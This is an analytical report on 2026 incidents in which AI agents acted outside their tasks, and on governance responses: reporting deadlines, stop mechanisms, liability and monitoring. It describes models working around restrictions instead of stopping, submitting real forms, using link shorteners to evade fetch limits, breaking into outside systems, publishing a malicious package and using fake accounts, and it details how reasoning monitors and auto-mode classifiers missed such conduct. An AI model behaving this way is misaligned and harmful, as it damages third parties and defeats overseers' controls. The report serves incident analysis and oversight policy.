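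Anthropic told Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip should have been easy to trace, because Anthropic had both trained the model and set the task. If the agent had been a customer's, the developer and the customer might each have held only part of the record.

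Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published an account of this and other cases, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It groups them into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
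- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, and that it notified each agency and briefed the White House. It does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable, but it makes the impact harder for outsiders to check.

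Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This would have prevented the police tip however the model behaved, but it also makes some tests less realistic. A narrower restriction would let a model read live pages while software blocked it from submitting forms. Anderson describes a separate case in which the model submitted forms on another government website instead of stopping just before that step. Blocking the submission in software would not depend on the model stopping on its own.

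### What the reporting deadlines cover

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long it takes to notice one.

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 October that its model did something dangerous on 18 July. The developer would have to report it by 4 October in New York and by 16 October in California, but in either case the incident would already have gone unnoticed for 75 days.

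Neither law would have required Anthropic to report the police tip. New York's had not taken effect, and a tip marked as spam is far below California's threshold of death, injury or catastrophic risk. Reports under both laws also go to state officials, but the police needed to hear about the tip before a detective spent time on it. A better rule for agents would also require notice to the affected organisation, even for fairly minor incidents.

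A short deadline brings an earlier warning but gives the developer less time to find out what happened. Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity incidents quickly in July, and later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models had believed. A law can allow for this by asking for a brief first notice and a fuller report later. To shorten a delay like the 81 days in Philadelphia, the law would also have to require regular searches of the logs, such as a weekly review of all forms that a developer's test agents had submitted to outside websites.

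### Stopping an action, an agent or a firm

People can stop an AI system at several points. The wider the stop, the more legitimate work it interrupts.

| What someone does | What keeps running | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses one payment | The agent, which may try another way | A genuine payment may have to wait |
| Revokes the agent's credential for the bank | Its access to other services | A person has to handle about 19 invoices a day |
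| Halts a job | Other jobs, and programs the model has already started elsewhere | Unfinished work |
| Withdraws a model | Other models, and any downloaded copies | All its users lose it, including those who had no problem |
| Suspends part of a firm's activity | Whatever the suspension doesn't cover | Idle chips and delayed products |

Refusing one action disrupts little, but it may not be enough when the agent looks for a way around the refusal. Anthropic therefore combines several steps in its test environments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models that aggressively probe or try to escape the environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it is carried out, ends the task and alerts a person.

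Revoking a credential works only if every service stops accepting it. Vogel mentions a tester of the personal assistant Instinct who received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account. A company can check that revocation works by revoking a credential and then trying to use it. Even a successful revocation doesn't delete information the assistant has already copied.

### How OpenAI halts a job

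In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for halting research jobs, which include training runs and tests. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a possible problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
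3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
4. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that saves the software from checking with Control Room every time. An agent that acted once a second could take another 35 actions before it stopped. The delay is measured from the decision to intervene, so it doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. It already stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, 日本時事新聞 reports.

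If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers, so a model or an employee can't keep a job running by disabling the control. But a fault in Control Room can also halt a large part of the company's research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the additional computing for monitoring at 20% during development, which would add about $22 million to a $112 million training run.

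OpenAI says that Control Room connects every research job that runs a model, but 凤凰网 reports that it covers all research on frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. An inspector should therefore ask for a list of the jobs it doesn't yet cover. OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown arrangements, so a customer can't assume that the 35-second limit applies to its own agent. The furniture maker's quickest dependable measure is to have the bank block the agent's credential.

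### Withdrawing a model or pausing a firm

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June. Hadfield points out that a register would give the government another way to do this. If officials suspended a model's registration, buyers would have to stop using it, even if the developer objected. But suspension would affect all of the model's customers at once. If 1,000 companies with purchasing agents like the furniture maker's relied on the same model, about 19,000 payments would be held up each working day until the companies switched to another model or had staff take over.

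Pausing part of a firm's work is slower and harder to define. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment in July. On 18 August, some of its largest planned runs were still on hold, but smaller-scale training and tests continued. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI chose to make both pauses. Governments' power to order a pause is much less certain, as the disputes over blocking a release showed.

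Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. The purchasing agent might already have booked a van to collect the timber but not yet paid for it. Staff need the log to find half-finished work, and they need to know who may order a stop outside working hours. Vogel recommends that, before deploying an assistant, companies decide who will investigate unauthorised actions, who can halt them and how users will get compensation.

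### Who may have to pay

The forger is liable for the €48,000 but may be impossible to find. The furniture maker will probably bear the loss, because it chose the agent's task and permissions, and it may still owe the real supplier for the timber. To recover the money from the model's developer, it would have to show that the model fell short of what the contract or the law required, and that this caused the loss. The developer could reply that a hold on payments to new accounts would have prevented the loss.

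Responsibility is less clear when an outsider loses money. Suppose the agent mistakenly orders ten times as much varnish as the furniture maker needs, and the supplier mixes it in good faith. The furniture maker might argue that nobody there approved the order. According to Vogel, companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by claiming that the AI acted autonomously, which rules out one version of this argument. This helps the supplier, but it doesn't settle whether the developer or the deployer should pay, and the supplier would still have to prove the rest of its case.

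Legislators could choose strict liability, under which the victim doesn't have to prove fault. Hadfield notes that they could place it on the user who sends out an agent or on the developer of the model behind it. The user is easier to identify if agents are registered, but may not be able to pay. The developer usually has more money and can improve the model for everyone, but can't see whether each customer has set sensible limits. For business agents, it seems best to let the victim claim from the deployer, which could then recover a share from the developer if the logs showed a fault in the model. If deployers always bore the whole loss, developers would have less reason to prevent such faults.

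Hadfield also sees a reasonable chance that the law will eventually treat agents as legal persons that can own property, make contracts and be sued, as companies can. Such agents would need assets or insurance. An uninsured agent with €5,000 that caused a loss of €48,000 would leave the victim €43,000 short, and owners could deliberately keep their agents' assets low. There is little reason to take that risk while an identifiable company is answerable for the agent.

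Some laws raise a further difficulty because they depend on what a person knew or intended. The false police tip came from a model, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead the police. Vogel reports that Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed that a company that builds or runs an agent could be in breach of the federal law against hacking if the agent recklessly caused damage. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, so earlier incident reports and logs could become important evidence. This might encourage firms to keep poor records, which is a reason to combine such a law with a duty to keep good ones.

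Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem" in the EU: several firms contribute to what an agent does, and disclosure duties do not adequately deal with this fragmented responsibility. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require model developers, the services that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This division is sensible, although it also spreads the burden beyond developers such as OpenAI. It would not settle the invoice case, in which the forger used a false document and didn't have to break into the agent or the bank.

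Moral responsibility may reach further than legal liability. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's limits in advance is answerable for what it does, even if they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. On this view, the group leader whose agent turned away every student owes them an explanation, even if none of them could sue.

For small losses, the contract matters more than the courts. Vogel describes how an investor, Jason Yeh, asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and Yeh was left with a $200 cancellation fee. Hardly anyone would sue over $200, so the terms of service need to specify who pays. In EqualAI's simulated crisis, the contracts with suppliers did not specify who would be responsible for an agent's mistakes. The furniture maker can avoid this by agreeing with its model's developer how long each will keep records,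 how soon each must report a fault and who will bear which losses.

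## How each level performed in the 2026 cybersecurity-test incidents

Four incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were far more serious than the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which did little harm. Something went wrong at each of the three levels, so the incidents can be used to compare them. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

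In each test, a Claude model had to break into the computers of a made-up company and find a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said that it had no internet access. But the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake.

| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did there | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered a stranger's machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its budget |
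| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The made-up company shared a name with a real one | Copied the real company's user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to reach its target through a public software library | Published a harmful package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out while it prepared a second package |
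| An internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into one company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

The seven runs each lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

### An environment nobody had verified

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between them. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on this point, because the models had not "escaped" from anything. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied mostly on one safeguard, the way the environment was set up, which nobody had checked properly.

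That spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run in other firms' environments. An inspector who visited only Anthropic would have seen a serious security programme and could easily have missed the fault.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the case as a weakness in the supply chain for tests rather than four separate model failures. That is a fair account of how the models got online, but it doesn't explain why they behaved so differently once they were there.

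Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with new requirements for its partners, which it published on 31 August. Partners must normally isolate the test from the internet and verify this before every evaluation. Before starting, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. They must monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model leaves the permitted area.

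Another requirement is that partners write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no access and this is false, it may conclude that whatever it reaches is part of the exercise. An instruction not to access the internet still applies if someone has left access open by mistake. The furniture maker could likewise tell its purchasing agent not to pay new accounts, rather than telling it that the bank will refuse such payments.

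A reliable way to give up would have helped two of the models more than an initial check that their tasks could be solved, because their targets disappeared during the run. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command failed because of another configuration error. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and told the model it could stop without penalty if the environment failed, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

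### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. It could reach only two of the three affected organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have stayed hidden much longer.

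The first search, which used an AI agent to look through the records, covered 141,006 test runs but overlooked a set of transcripts that included the January incident. After finding that incident in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. Software first picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, with signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

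Before July, the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. Six of the runs in the first search involved a break-in. A random sample of 10% would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% chance of including the one run in which Mythos 5 published its package. Sampling can find common faults, but software has to search every run to find rare and severe ones.

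Even the larger search could have missed incidents. Its first stage would have missed any model that reached the internet without leaving one of the expected signs. Its second stage used Claude to judge Claude, so it may have shared the blind spots of the models it was checking. Reporting deadlines don't start until a company knows about an incident, and finding out can be very expensive. As The Next Web points out, few developers could search on this scale. But most have far fewer transcripts to search, so a duty to search could still be affordable for them.

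### What testing before release had missed

A month before Anthropic found the incidents, it corrected the Mythos 5 system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. In the corrected summary, Anthropic (2026) put the risk from misalignment at "very low" instead of "low". Its tests had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave as badly as it did in the incidents.

Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same two faults: recklessness, which is a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. For example, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic's testers had not thought to try a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

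An ability test would not have found the problem either, because Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. Researchers showed the responses it had received from outside systems, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% to have come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1% of them, and it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

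Researchers then replayed parts of the run with changes. Given stronger hints that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility more often but acted much as before. When one line stated outright that a server was on the live internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Reminders of the task's limits also became less effective within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder had come three turns earlier. In runs of well over a thousand actions, an instruction at the start could not be expected to restrain the model by itself.

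Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but it identified a decision that probably made matters worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks with a genuine obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release.

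The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it graded biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. The original tests were too imprecise to settle the choice, so the company relied on the preference of the staff who used the model. An inspector could have learned of the trade-off by interviewing those staff, but an outsider testing only the finished model would not have known a second version existed.

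### Newer models in a simulated replication

Anthropic built simulated exercises to measure how often its models would repeat the behaviour. In the first, the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The second used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of its test environment.

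| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better than Mythos 5 in both exercises. But in the first exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which is better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that each new model is safer than the last. The improvement was clearer in the second exercise.

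Anthropic cautions against reading much into the exact figures. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work would present a model with such an impossible task. In every run with severe harm, the model's output had also correctly described something about the situation as fake. If models are more reckless when they detect that a test is artificial, figures of around 30% overstate what Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would do on the real internet.

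Tests could also make a model look safer than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July, and later compared it with newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found much less of the behaviour in the newer models. Anthropic suggested that better training might partly explain this, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised they were being evaluated. A buyer can reasonably conclude that Mythos 5 was the riskiest of these models, but not that a newer one would harm outsiders in a third of such exercises or fewer.

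### The checks that were switched off

During the tests, the models ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released products, because filters that blocked hacking would have kept the tests from accurately measuring what the models could do. So nothing checked individual actions when the isolation failed. Anthropic later ran the transcripts of the three main incidents through several of its checks.

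| Check | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | Blocked 55% of actions, probably enough to prevent harm | Blocked 66%, probably enough | Blocked 7%, probably not enough |
| Monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards | Caught, flagging about 50% of actions | Missed, flagging about 1% | Caught |

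The cyber classifiers had a perfect record, but they would have prevented the incidents by preventing the tests. They reacted almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When researchers showed them only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet. They are therefore useful for stopping members of the public who want to attack someone, but unsuitable for tests in which hacking is the assigned work.

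Auto mode had a different weakness, which was that its instructions tell it to allow legitimate security exercises, and the research model's attack looked much like one. Auto mode calls in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If blocks fell at random, a 66% block rate would reach the first limit after about seven actions on average. At 7%, a person would usually hear of the problem only at the second limit, after about 286 actions. These numbers would change if the model changed course after a block, but an agent could do much more damage at the lower rate before anyone was called.

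The monitor that reads reasoning missed Mythos 5's behaviour because it accepted the model's repeated statements that the internet was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. With the research model, the monitor found nothing to flag in the actions alone, and it would probably have missed the incident if the model's reasoning had not described the harm it had caused. A company could run such a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate whatever either run flags.

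The new live monitors check for escape attempts and unexpected internet access rather than hacking itself, so they can stay on during a hacking test. Anthropic says they reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, but gives no rate. It built them after learning of the first three incidents, so their success on the incident transcripts is weak evidence that they would catch a new kind of failure.

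### Whether isolation would have been enough

Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is hard to dispute, since the models used a connection that was already open. A working barrier would have stopped Mythos 5 even at its most reckless, and checking a barrier takes much less time than retraining a model. The furniture maker can run a similar check before deploying its agent by trying to pay an account that isn't on file and confirming that the bank refuses.

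Anthropic also holds that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail", and two other incidents that summer support this. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a flaw that nobody knew about. AISI had deliberately opened its environment to the internet, so it could not rely on isolation. Seven models made 122 runs there, and XenoSpectrum reports that 10 of the runs included actions outside the permitted area. Mythos 5, which made 43 runs, accounted for nine of the 10.

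In the worst incident, Mythos 5 mistook a real developer's software project for part of its target. It proposed a harmful change to the code and used fake accounts to press for approval. Another developer read the proposal and warned that it was malicious. The project never accepted the change, though the model kept trying until its run ended. This check on an individual action came from someone unconnected to the test, who had a single proposal to read. Nobody was in a position to make a similar check when Opus 4.7 copied a company's records.

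Good behaviour by the model is not yet dependable enough to replace a barrier. In July Anthropic took some encouragement from the research model, the newest of the three, because it had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When researchers later replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky. A model's tendencies still affect how much harm follows once a barrier has failed, and better training can reduce that harm.

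### An investigation by the company itself

Almost everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, commissioned the tests and sells some of the safeguards it later tried out. It has published a good deal that reflects badly on it, including a transcript of the Mythos 5 run. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but six weeks later, after more thorough analysis, it described the models' behaviour as misaligned. The first account, which was more favourable to the company, had relied heavily on what the models said they believed.

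Seven runs in one partner's environments show that such failures can occur, but are too few to show how often. The replays help explain why they occur, although Anthropic used AI graders for much of the analysis and could not check all their verdicts by hand.

METR, whose agreement with Anthropic gives it access to staff and transcripts, had published no findings on the four incidents by early December. Two of its other publications are easy to mistake for such findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI's models and Hugging Face. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of that report, which Anthropic wrote in August. The reviewers used only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers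 say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.

METR has argued that outside researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. They would need that access to test Anthropic's most useful explanation of why Mythos 5 behaved so badly, which is that Anthropic left certain exercises out of the training. Outsiders can do so only by examining those exercises and comparing the two versions of the model.
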